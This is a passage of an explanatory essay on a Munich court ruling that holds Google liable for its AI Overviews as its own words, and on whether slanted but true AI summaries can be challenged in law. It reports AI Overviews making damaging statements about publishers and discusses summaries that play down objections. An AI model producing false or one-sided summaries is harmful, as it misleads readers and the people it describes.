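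Google argued that users could follow the links and check. The court replied that an overview makes sense by itself and gives readers no particular reason to check it. It also noted that Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it. Google says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that the company is set to appeal.

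Two principles in the judgment would make it hard to use against a slanted but true summary. First, people and companies must generally tolerate true statements of fact, even damaging ones. Second, LG München I will prohibit an implied claim only if it is a factual claim that readers are compelled to infer. The publishers also asked the court to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way. The court refused, finding that neither overview contained the statement and that readers might at most have formed that opinion themselves. This is puzzling, because the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with almost exactly that statement. The principle doesn't depend on that finding, though. Similarly, someone who read the second summary of the car-free street might conclude that the plan was unpopular, but nothing in the summary forces that conclusion.

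There may also be no one who can sue over a slanted summary. The court accepted that both publishers were directly affected because the overviews named them. A company could make the same argument about a one-sided summary of its products, although it would still have to overcome the rule on true statements. The 40 people who opposed the car-free street would find it harder to sue, since a summary that plays down their opinion doesn't damage anyone's reputation. The court said the EU's AI Act didn't help the publishers, because it lets people complain to a regulator but leaves claims like theirs to other laws.

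Other laws may apply to how someone slanted a summary, even if the summary is true. China's rule against unlabelled advertising covers even accurate articles. US federal agencies must consider the comments on their proposed regulations. If officials read only a summary that left out a serious objection, the people who raised it might argue that the agency had ignored it. They would have to show that the objection was important enough to need an answer, but not that the summary was false.
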